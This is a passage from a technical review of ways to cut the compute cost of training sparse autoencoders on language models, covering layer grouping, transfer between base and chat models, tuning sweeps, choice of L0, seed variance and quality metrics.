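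On Pythia-160M, dividing all layers but the last into five groups gives an AMAD of 0.231, while six groups give 0.179, so the method uses six: layers 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. The last layer gets its own SAE because its errors follow a different pattern.

The threshold is fairly loose, since a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36°. Single-layer groups also lower the average because their distance is zero. Without layer 2, the other five groups on Pythia-160M average about 0.215, above the threshold. Ghilardi and colleagues chose 0.2 because quality fell faster beyond it on three Pythia models. They evaluated the method on the same three models, so the threshold may not suit others.

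Each SAE trains on a billion tokens, and for each token the program picks one layer of the group at random. In a group of four layers, each layer therefore supplies about 250 million activations. If harvesting the activations takes *A* FLOPs and training one SAE takes *T*, then training one SAE per group instead of one per layer reduces the total for *L* layers in *G* groups from *A* + *LT* to *A* + *GT*.

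The table compares three options, all with TopK SAEs at *k* = 128. The full-width and group SAEs have 16 latents per activation dimension. The narrower SAEs, one per layer, use the same compute as the group SAEs. Errors are the fraction of variance unexplained. The full-width figures are approximate because they come from the paper's statement that grouping raised the error by about 1.5 points on all three models.

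| Subject model | Layers grouped | Groups | Compute saved | Error, full-width SAE per layer | Error, Group-SAE | Error, narrower SAE per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 42.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 53.3% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 53.7% | 16.7% | 18.2% | 18.8% |

The compute savings appear to leave out the last layer's SAE, and including it lowers them to between 39 and 51%. They are also calculated for dense arithmetic. With sparse kernels, harvesting activations takes a larger share of the total compute, and the saving on Pythia-1B is only about a third.

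Grouping raises the error by 9 to 16%, so part of the saving comes from accepting a worse reconstruction. We can use the narrower SAEs to estimate the saving at equal error if we assume that error falls steadily with each doubling of width. Per-layer SAEs would then need 20 to 40% more arithmetic than Group-SAE to match its error, so grouping would save 18 to 28% of the SAE arithmetic, compared with 45 to 61% at equal width.

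Grouping preserves the subject model's predictions better than narrowing the SAEs does. Inserting a Group-SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 5.9 to 6.4%, about 0.6 percentage points more than with full-width SAEs, while the narrower SAEs raised it by 7.1 to 8.1%. By this measure, the same estimate gives a saving of 34 to 49%.

How the groups are chosen matters less than grouping itself. Evenly spaced groups had 4 to 6% more reconstruction error than groups chosen by angle, but they harmed predictions only slightly more on the two larger models and less on Pythia-160M (5.4% against 6.0%).

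Sharing an SAE across a group of layers hardly changed how interpretable its latents were. In an automated test of 64 latents from each SAE, the chosen groups scored close to single-layer SAEs, and scores fell only when groups covered layers farther apart. Grouping also halves the number of latents that need descriptions, and describing a large set can cost thousands of dollars.

Most latents in a group fired most strongly at one layer and more weakly at its neighbours. Their activity spread across more layers in larger models and in early layers, while latents for the first and last layers of a group were more specific to those layers. This fits with neighbouring layers sharing many features, but some latents serve only one layer, which leaves fewer for the others. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models, with one activation function and one ratio of latents to dimensions.

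### The total for 26 layers

The saving for a whole model depends on how many SAEs still need full training. The table gives the estimated compute for training SAEs on the residual stream at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents per SAE and 8 billion tokens for each full run. Every plan includes running the model once over 8 billion tokens to collect activations from all layers, which takes 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

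The group plan has ten groups for the first 25 layers, about the same ratio of groups to layers as in the two larger Pythia models, and a separate SAE for the last layer. The transfer plans train each copied SAE on a tenth of the usual tokens, a fraction that is assumed rather than measured. The sparse-kernel column assumes *k* = 32.

| Plan | Full runs | Short runs | Tokens through SAEs | Total FLOPs, dense | Total FLOPs, sparse kernels |
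|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train every layer separately | 26 | 0 | 208 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Train one SAE per group | 11 | 0 | 88 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Train every third layer, copy to its neighbours | 9 | 17 | 86 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Train one layer, copy from layer to layer | 1 | 25 | 28 billion | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ |

Grouping layers and copying to neighbours take about the same compute, but copying to neighbours produces a separate SAE for every layer. Copying from layer to layer takes the least compute, but each short run has to wait for the one before it, whereas the SAEs in the other plans can mostly train in parallel. Any feature that the first SAE misses may also stay missing in all the later ones.

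With sparse kernels, the plan that uses the least compute still takes 43% as much as separate training, because most of the remaining compute goes to harvesting activations. Copying could reduce harvesting too, since the layers with short runs need only a tenth of the activations. Grouping layers saves disk space, because the program stores one activation per group for each token instead of one per layer. At 16 bits, this cuts storage from about 960 TB to 410 TB.

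### From a base model to its chat version

Reusing an SAE on a fine-tuned version of its original model can avoid both training a new SAE and collecting new activations, except those needed to check that the SAE still works. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the middle layers of base models and their chat versions, then swapped them. For Mistral-7B, whose SAEs had about 131,000 latents each, the chat model's loss on ordinary text was nearly the same with the base SAE as with the chat SAE, though the base SAE used more active latents. Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

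Two SAEs with similar loss recovered scores can still differ noticeably in how much they harm predictions. The chat model's normal loss was 1.70, and replacing its activations with zeros raised it by 8.67 to 10.37. One percentage point of loss recovered is therefore 0.087 units of loss, or 5% of the model's normal loss. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the activations with zeros is an unrealistic baseline.

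The added loss avoids this problem because it compares each model directly with its unmodified version. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a Gemma Scope SAE trained on the base Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The added loss was less than 3% higher for the chat model, although it was large for both.

Researchers now reuse base-model SAEs on chat models. For Gemma 2 9B, Google DeepMind trained separate SAEs on the chat model at layers 9, 20 and 31, using 4 or 8 billion tokens each, to compare with the base SAEs. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites that comparison as confirming that base SAEs transfer, applies them to all 42 layers of the chat model, and reports high loss recovered across all layers. Training 42 new SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens each would have taken about 1.2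 × 10²⁰ FLOPs with dense arithmetic.

### Where transfer fails

SAEs reused on another model most often fail on very large activations. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on one model badly reconstructs the other model's largest activations, mostly at the start of a sequence and at newlines. These activations occurred on at most 0.22% of tokens, but the errors affected later tokens when the SAE ran inside the model. The researchers therefore excluded them from most tests, including those behind the good results above for Mistral and Qwen.

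The base SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B did not transfer to the chat version of that model at all, probably because the two models' weights differed by an unusually large amount. Comparing the weights is therefore a quick first check. A second is to measure the SAE's error on some of the new model's activations. Kissane and colleagues needed only 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for their tests.

Reuse also seems to work less well at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in masked tokens instead of going from left to right. With both kinds inserted into the tuned model, the base SAEs worked about as well as the tuned ones except at layer 27, the deepest, where their effects on the model's loss diverged. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in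 Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in Qwen3-1.7B. An SAE trained on the base model at layer 27, also the last, explained only 50% of the variance in the instruction-tuned model, on 549 items that the model refused or got wrong.

The Qwen result has no base-model figure for the same items, so it does not show how much of the missing half is due to fine-tuning. Group-SAE also had to treat the last layer separately, so a common cause is plausible. The final activations feed directly into next-token prediction, so they may depend more on what the model has learned to output.

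### What a short fine-tune restores

Kissane and colleagues repaired their Mistral SAE by training it further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with the 800 million used to train the chat SAE from scratch. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the one trained from scratch, this time with the large ones included, and it used notably fewer active latents.

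Fine-tuning the existing SAE used 1/160 as many tokens as training a new one, which cut the computation for both harvesting activations and training the SAE by the same factor. Running Mistral-7B to its middle layer takes about 7.1 GFLOPs per token, and a dense SAE training step adds about 6.4 GFLOPs per token, so the total falls from about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to 7 × 10¹⁶. Elapsed time may fall less, because fine-tuning used batches of 256 tokens instead of 4,096 and so still made about a tenth as many updates.

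Kissane and colleagues made this first attempt on one layer of one model and did not tune the settings. They also did not check whether the fine-tuned SAE's latents were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

### Training checkpoints and larger models

A researcher could fine-tune SAEs in the same way across a model's training checkpoints, starting each one from the SAE for the previous checkpoint. Training a separate SAE on 800 million tokens at each of 50 checkpoints would take 40 billion tokens. If fine-tuning took only 5 million tokens at each later checkpoint, as it did for the Mistral chat model, the whole series would take 1.05 billion tokens, about 38 times fewer.

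The Mistral budget may be much too low for checkpoints from early in training, when the model is still forming its features and its activations change quickly. A sensible token budget would depend on how much the model changes between checkpoints. Late in training, 5 million tokens might be enough, while widely spaced early checkpoints might need nearly a full run. This approach also keeps latents in the same positions in the dictionary, so a researcher can follow one latent over time, although its meaning may drift.

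SAEs can also be transferred between models of different sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) from one model's residual stream to another's and use it to convert the SAE's weights. Initializing a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's in this way reduced training compute by up to about 50%. But the larger model's SAE then starts with only as many latents as the smaller model's, which may be too few.

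### Features that a reused dictionary misses

The main objection to reuse is that a dictionary can reconstruct a changed model's activations without having a latent for what changed. For example, the toy dictionary from the first section has two latents, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If fine-tuning adds a feature along (1, 0), an activation of (5, 0) gives these latents the values 3 and 4, which reconstruct it exactly. But neither latent stands for the new feature, and both already stand for something else.

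A rare new feature that the dictionary cannot represent barely lowers explained variance, but it may be the reason for studying the fine-tuned model. For example, the feature might make the model refuse a request.

The tests on Mistral were poorly suited to finding features specific to chat. Kissane and colleagues trained both SAEs on general text and mostly evaluated them on it, where such features should rarely fire. In a smaller test on about 50 instructions and the chat model's replies, both SAEs reconstructed activations worse than they did on general text, and the base SAE again did about as well as the chat SAE. Neither had been trained on chat data, so similar scores could mean that both missed the same features.

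Explained variance can also mislead about whether an SAE is being applied to the right layer. The Qwen study first measured 82% because a check mistakenly used activations from layer 23 instead of layer 27. At layer 27, explained variance was only 50%, but changing the chosen latents still flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tested. Some latents can therefore be useful even if the SAE reconstructs activations poorly overall, and an SAE that reconstructs them well can still lack important latents.

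Comparing individual latents is more informative. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs latents from separate SAEs for the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B, the model on which transfer failed. Only about half of the pairs passed the paper's filter. The remaining pairs spanned very similar spaces, scoring 0.84 (random pairs score 0.008), but the relations between individual latents matched less well, scoring 0.25. The unmatched latents are not necessarily new features, because two SAEs trained on the same model also learn partly different latents. The comparison used only 22,500 tokens.

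Crosscoders learn one dictionary for both models, which lets researchers look for new features directly. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* notes that earlier work had found concepts with no direction in the base model, as the objection predicts, but argues that some of them only appeared to be new because of the crosscoder's sparsity penalty. The objection therefore holds for some features, but possibly for fewer than the first crosscoders suggested.

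A short fine-tune may not add the missing latents, since 5 million tokens contain few examples of any rare feature. Kissane and colleagues also fine-tuned on general text, which would rarely contain features specific to chat. They suggest using instructions and the chat model's own replies, but did not try it. For reuse across layers, Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise note that comparisons are still needed to establish which structure is preserved between layers.

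## How much do tuning sweeps and failed runs add to the bill?

Most published efficiency figures, such as FLOPs per token or speedup per step, cover only one successful run of the final configuration. A whole project can easily take ten times as much compute, because it also includes the runs used to find and check that configuration and the runs that failed. A researcher who fine-tunes an existing SAE can reuse its settings, but one who trains from scratch has to find them.

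Users need only some of these extra runs. A user who wants one good SAE has to choose its sparsity, learning rate and any settings specific to the method. An author who wants to show that a method beats its rivals also has to tune the rivals, train at many widths and sparsities to draw a curve, and repeat runs to measure noise. Users don't have to repeat the author's runs if the recommended settings also suit their model.

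### Runs implied by the published sweeps

The table counts every combination of the settings listed in each of three papers. These run counts are upper bounds, because the researchers may not have trained every combination. The token counts assume that every run went to full length.

| Sweep | Settings varied | Runs, at most | Tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU baseline, Gao and colleagues | 4 learning rates, 5 penalties, 2 resampling periods | 40 | 2.0 trillion |
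| Gated baseline, Gao and colleagues | 3 learning rates, 5 penalties | 15 | 0.6 trillion |
| ProLU baseline, Gao and colleagues | 3 learning rates, 6 penalties, 2 gradient approximations | 36 | 1.4 trillion |
| Switch SAE balancing weight, Mudide and colleagues | 11 weights, 2 numbers of experts | 22 | 18 billion |
| KronSAE, Kurochkin and colleagues | *m*, *h*, L0, width, layer, subject model | 864 | 216 billion |

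OpenAI's three baselines took 91 runs and 4 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many tokens as it used for its 16-million-latent dictionary. But the baselines were much narrower. If they all had 32,768 latents, together they needed about a fifth as much dense arithmetic per activation dimension as the large run. These runs were only for comparison, so someone who adopts TopK does not need them.

Gao and colleagues searched for the best learning rate by training SAEs at six widths and seven learning rates. The 42 runs took about 95 billion tokens in total to converge. Measured as latents times tokens, the whole grid was under 1% of the size of their 16-million-latent run. They used searches at small widths to extrapolate the best rate for large ones, and Mudide and colleagues later set their learning rate by the same scaling rule.

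Tuning can take little compute when the method itself needs little. Mudide and colleagues made 22 runs to choose the weight of the balancing loss. By their FLOP formula, those runs together take about as much SAE arithmetic as one TopK run of the same width. The error was not very sensitive to the weight, and the same value was best for 16 and 32 experts. But if each run had streamed its own activations, harvesting them would have taken about 12 times as much arithmetic as the SAEs.

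KronSAE has two structural settings that a TopK SAE lacks, the number of heads *h* and the number of base rows *m*. At 65,536 latents, 14 of the combinations in the sweep by Kurochkin and colleagues are possible, and trying them all at one L0 would take about eight times the encoder arithmetic of one TopK run. Using *m* = 4 and *n* = 8 saves 62% of the encoder arithmetic per run, so a researcher who chose those settings would have to train about 12 more SAEs to make up for the search. The search is unnecessary if the paper's recommended settings suit the new model.

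### One run for many values of k

Setting *k* directly instead of searching over penalty values saves the most when there is a single target L0. Someone who wants SAEs at five L0 levels needs at least five runs with either method, and the runs in a penalty search are less likely to be wasted because each yields a usable SAE at some L0.

HierarchicalTopK, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, trains one SAE for every *k* up to a maximum *K*. The encoder picks the *K* largest latents as usual. The program then reconstructs the activation from the largest latent alone, from the largest two, and so on, and averages the errors:

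$$\hat{x}_j = b_{pre} + \sum_{i\in \mathrm{top}_j} z_i\,d_i, \qquad L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|x-\hat{x}_j\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{top}_j$ is the set of the *j* largest latents on that token. In the toy dictionary from the first section, the activation (3.4, 3.7) has latents of 5 and 0.5. The first alone leaves an error of 0.25 and both together leave none, so the loss for *K* = 2 is 0.125. An ordinary TopK loss would count only the final zero. Matryoshka SAEs also add up nested reconstructions, but they nest fixed groups of latents, whereas HierarchicalTopK orders the latents afresh on each token.

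The researchers trained one such SAE with *K* = 128 and 65,536 latents on a billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the only layer and model the evidence covers. It matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at *k* = 32, 64 and 128, and users could pick any L0 up to 128 after training. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at L0 = 128 as at 32, while the scores of the ordinary SAEs fell as L0 rose. Above 128, BatchTopK kept improving up to an L0 of 512.

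Whether this saves time depends on the code. T-Tech published these step times in milliseconds for an SAE of the same size:

| *k* or *K* | TopK, compiled PyTorch | Hierarchical, compiled PyTorch | TopK, sparse kernel | Hierarchical, sparse kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 11.7 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 128 | 18.9 | 43.9 | 8.0 | 10.6 |

With kernels, one hierarchical step at *K* = 128 takes 10.6 ms, about half the 19.9 ms needed in total for one step of each of the three separate TopK SAEs. With compiled PyTorch, the hierarchical step is slower than the three separate steps, at 43.9 ms compared with 39.4 ms. It also needs 19.8 GiB of memory, compared with 2.9 GiB with kernels, because it stores all 128 partial reconstructions for each token.

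Balagansky and colleagues report a smaller overhead, with their hierarchical kernel only 1% slower than the matching TopK kernel. They tested it on a batch of 64 tokens, which is small enough that it may hide some of the difference. They also found that computing the error at only every eighth value of *j* gave the same quality, but using every 64th value made the SAE much worse below an L0 of 128.

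### What a badly chosen L0 does to the latents

Most sweeps over L0 produce a curve of error against sparsity and leave the user to choose an L0 from it. This choice matters if, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong*, the wrong L0 gives incorrect features.

The tests used artificial activations built from known features. In the smallest test, five features each fired on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned them exactly. An SAE that started at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8 drifted away from it. If one feature tended to occur with the others, the others' latents took on some of its direction, and if it tended to be absent when they were present, their latents took on a negative amount of it.

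This mixing lowers reconstruction error. In a larger test with a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher who chose between the two by error would discard the correct one. Setting L0 too high also damaged the SAE, but many latents stayed correct.

For language models, where nobody knows the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the decoder directions overlap:

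$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big| .$$

Mixing makes the directions more alike, so the average overlap between them should be lowest near the right L0. Measuring it takes little compute. For 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it takes as much arithmetic as a dense training step on about 2,700 tokens. But the metric can only compare trained SAEs, so the researchers trained a series of them at different L0 levels, with three seeds per level and 500 million tokens per SAE. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, sparse probing scores peaked at an L0 of about 200, just above the level where the overlap rose sharply. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

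The evidence for avoiding a very low L0 is stronger than the evidence for any exact value. The Gemma curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU may need a less careful search, because a wide range of penalties led to nearly the same, correct L0 in the artificial tests.

A sweep of six L0 levels with three seeds each would take 18 runs. If they all share one harvest of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the sweep costs 6.3 times as much as a single run when both use dense arithmetic, or 2.2 times as much when both use sparse kernels. With sparse kernels, harvesting accounts for 93% of the cost of a single run but 43% of the cost of the sweep. A more efficient SAE therefore saves a larger share of the cost of a sweep than of a single run.

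A single run that starts dense and becomes sparser might cut search costs by replacing part of a sweep. When the researchers started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to the correct 11, the SAE still learned the right features, but it did not fully recover when training started at 2. The researchers hope to set L0 automatically during training, but their metric still requires the sweep.

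These results also raise a doubt about HierarchicalTopK, because its loss rewards good reconstruction from very few latents. With *K* = 128, every term in the loss uses fewer latents than the L0 of about 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* favours for Gemma 2 2B. The interpretability scores show no sign of damage, but Balagansky and colleagues did not test sparse probing.

### Repeat runs with different seeds

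Even with the same settings, an SAE's random starting weights affect which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents with an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. A latent counted as shared if its encoder row and decoder column had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

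Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents that appeared under only one seed were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses some useful features.

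By this criterion, the two Pythia SAEs together contain about 52,000 distinct latents and took twice the compute of one. If the tokens needed for convergence grow as $M^{0.6}$, where $M$ is the number of latents, as Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2 small, a single SAE with 52,000 latents would also take about twice the compute of one Pythia SAE. Training a second seed to find more latents is therefore not especially wasteful, but it yields two overlapping dictionaries instead of one.

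Some ways of saving compute may make an SAE's latents depend more on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that latents from different seeds overlapped more after longer training, and more in ReLU and Gated SAEs than in TopK SAEs. Overlap fell as the dictionary got wider. Comparing methods by their latents therefore requires several seeds per method, and short TopK runs may need more seeds than long ReLU runs.

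### Failed runs and project totals

Authors usually mention failures only to explain a fix. Gao and colleagues, for example, describe their remedies for unstable training on GPT-4 but do not say how many runs failed. A run can also fail without crashing, as when Goodfire's JumpReLU SAEs missed their target L0.

Training a whole suite of SAEs with one recipe avoids most tuning, but some of the SAEs can be weak. He and colleagues trained all their Qwen3 SAEs with the same learning rate and penalty coefficient, and set only the target L0. On the smallest model, the 65,536-latent SAEs for the attention output of layer 2 explained unusually little variance at both sparsity levels. The researchers suggest that this layer is harder to decompose, but settings chosen for it might also have helped.

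Few papers report the compute used by a whole project. Balagansky and colleagues report about 20 GPU-days on H100s, including preliminary experiments. They describe at least 11 final SAEs besides the JumpReLU baselines, so if the runs were about equally long, the one hierarchical SAE accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Kurochkin and colleagues report a total for KronSAE that is more than 16 times as large. Mudide and colleagues list every value in their sweep but give no GPU time.

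## By which measure of quality should a saving be judged?

Even a full count of compute, including sweeps and failed runs, has to be weighed against the quality of the dictionary, and no single measure of quality is good enough for this. Reconstruction error is precise, but it can fall without the latents becoming more useful. Tests of the latents are closer to what researchers want to know, but most are too noisy to separate similar SAEs, and some give SAEs with partly random weights nearly the same scores as fully trained ones. A method can therefore look like a large saving on one measure and a loss on another.

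### What the comparison holds fixed

Methods given the same compute often differ in dictionary width, and Gao and colleagues object to comparing errors across widths. A wider dictionary has a larger set of latents from which the active ones are selected, so it reaches a low error more easily.

At the same L0, a wider dictionary can record more about each activation because it offers more possible sets of active latents. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 330 bits per token in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 522 bits in a dictionary of a million.

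In the limiting case, the infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1 from the first section, there is a latent for every possible direction, so the dictionary amounts to a list of activations. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but it shows that lower error at a fixed L0 does not necessarily mean better latents.

Comparing SAEs of the same width avoids this problem but ignores compute, which an efficiency method is supposed to reduce. In the matched-FLOPs runs of Mudide and colleagues, the Switch SAE with eight experts had eight times as many latents as the TopK SAE, but having more latents to choose from explains little of its advantage. Its active latents all come from one expert, so specifying them takes only 3 more bits than in the TopK SAE, to identify the expert. An ordinary dictionary as wide as the whole Switch SAE would need 96 more bits than the TopK SAE.

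Counting training steps instead of FLOPs can change the result too. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared how well the usual SAE encoder and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have an extra hidden layer, predict known sparse codes from small artificial data. The MLPs learned in fewer steps and ended up more accurate, but each step took more arithmetic. MLPs of every size needed about the same total number of FLOPs to overtake the SAE's final accuracy. With fewer FLOPs than that, a researcher would do better with the SAE.

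An SAE's measured quality also depends on L0, the number of latents active on each input. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic test in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the true features at an L0 of 20 but only 23.4% at an L0 of 50. A comparison at one L0 can therefore favour a method that would do worse at another.

### Reconstruction error and massive activations

Reconstruction error depends on the units of measurement. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies a language model's readout, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each possible output. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second.

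SAEs were trained on two versions of the same activations, one scaled and one unscaled. On three language-model checkpoints, the SAEs trained without scaling had lower error, measured before scaling, in all 18 combinations of task and sparsity. The SAEs trained with scaling reconstructed the output scores better in 17 of the 18. Both versions contained the same information, so which SAEs did better depended on where the error was measured. In a control with a small set of output labels, longer training also shrank the gap between the two from 0.0198 to 0.0016, so a comparison after short training would have made the gap look about twelve times as large.

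A few very large activations can distort the error even more. Language models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates, mostly on particular tokens such as the first in a sequence. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layer along a single direction, the first principal component. If $w_1$ is this direction's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into two parts:

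$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the first direction almost perfectly, so the total FVU is close to $(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}$. When $w_1$ is near 1, even a large error in the other directions adds little to the total.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first direction unexplained. Cutting the remaining error by a third would raise the total variance explained by only about 0.01 percentage points.

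Delisle and Tan removed the first direction from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, which takes almost no arithmetic. At the same *k*, this cut the remaining error by 33.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% on the other models. The method uses one extra number per token, but on Qwen nearly all of the gain remained when they reduced *k* by one to compensate.

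How much error the headline figure hides depends on how researchers prepare the activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the first direction was 10.9 times the total error on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalised activations that the SAE receives. The ratio was also close to 1 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Leaving out the first token of each sequence reduced the first direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% on Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. Explained variance, and any conversion of error into equivalent compute, can therefore be compared between two papers only if both prepared the activations in the same way.

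Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in SAEs trained with other seeds. The table shows the percentage that reappeared.

| Subject model | Variance along the first direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
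| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 97 |

By this measure, ReLU SAEs are the best of the four, although they usually have the highest reconstruction error. A TopK SAE can rebuild the first direction from many partly aligned latents whose other components cancel, and each seed finds a different set. The L1 penalty in ReLU SAEs discourages such sets because they need larger latent values. A TopK SAE can also benefit from a small L1 penalty, which on GPT-2 raised the shared percentage from 6.4 to 94.9 and changed L0 and the error by less than 1%. That experiment used small dictionaries, with four latents per activation dimension, and 5 million distinct activations.

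Even without massive activations, a low error does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

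### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered measures how well the subject model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The usual definition is

$$\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{orig}-H_0},$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^{*}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation (zero-ablation). A score of 1 means no damage, and a score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros.

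Replacing the residual stream with zeros destroys most of what the model has computed, so the resulting loss, $H_0$, is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well on loss recovered. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. Yet when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

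On the Mistral chat model, one percentage point of loss recovered equals 5% of the normal loss, so a score of 98.2% would mean a loss 9% above normal.

Gao and colleagues prefer to express the damage as equivalent pretraining compute. This requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the subject model's family, and most researchers outside the company that trained the model do not have that information. Reporting the added loss is simpler.

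Percentages near 100 also make differences between methods look small. The sparsest expander SAE of Mendoza-Smith recovered 81.7% of the loss and the dense SAE recovered 94.7%, but the expander SAE left 3.5 times as much unrecovered (18.3% against 5.3%).

In the tests in *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against feature splitting and absorption, every kind of SAE except Matryoshka recovered all of the loss, a score of 1, at the sparsity levels tested. The score can even exceed 1 if the model predicts the test text better with the SAE's reconstruction than with its original activations. KL divergence avoids this because any change from the model's original predictions raises it above zero.

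### What SAEBench found about the latents

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs relied on error at a given L0. Its more than 200 SAEs, of seven kinds, have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Four of its eight measures are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and feature absorption. The other four test whether changing or removing latents has the intended effect:

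- **Unlearning.** Suppressing the latents for a topic should lower the model's test scores on that topic and no others.
- **RAVEL.** Changing some latents should make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** A classifier has learned to rely on gender when it should detect profession, and removing the latents for gender should correct it.
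- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Removing the latents for one class should harm the classifier for that class and leave the others alone.

Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better scores on the other tests. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka. Yet Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight tests at L0 from 40 to 200. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than P-annealing SAEs, which use a modified sparsity penalty, but showed more absorption. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss but were the best at sparse probing with one latent when L0 was above 200.

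The effect of width also depended on the test. Wider dictionaries recovered more loss and had more interpretable latents, but absorption got worse, and so did SCR for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues trained every width on the same number of tokens, so a dictionary with 65,000 latents used 16 times the arithmetic of one with 4,000 and, for most designs, separated concepts less well.

Results on image models are similar. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared SAE latents with human-labelled concepts, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Wider dictionaries could match the labelled concepts less well, and moderate widths gave the best trade-off. An efficiency method that makes it practical to train a wider dictionary may therefore not improve the features.

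Karvonen and colleagues also scored some SAEs during training. Many scores reached most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million tokens. Even so, making training ten times shorter may reduce quality. The researchers warn that small gains in score may hide large improvements in the latents, especially in wide dictionaries.

### Random baselines that score almost as well

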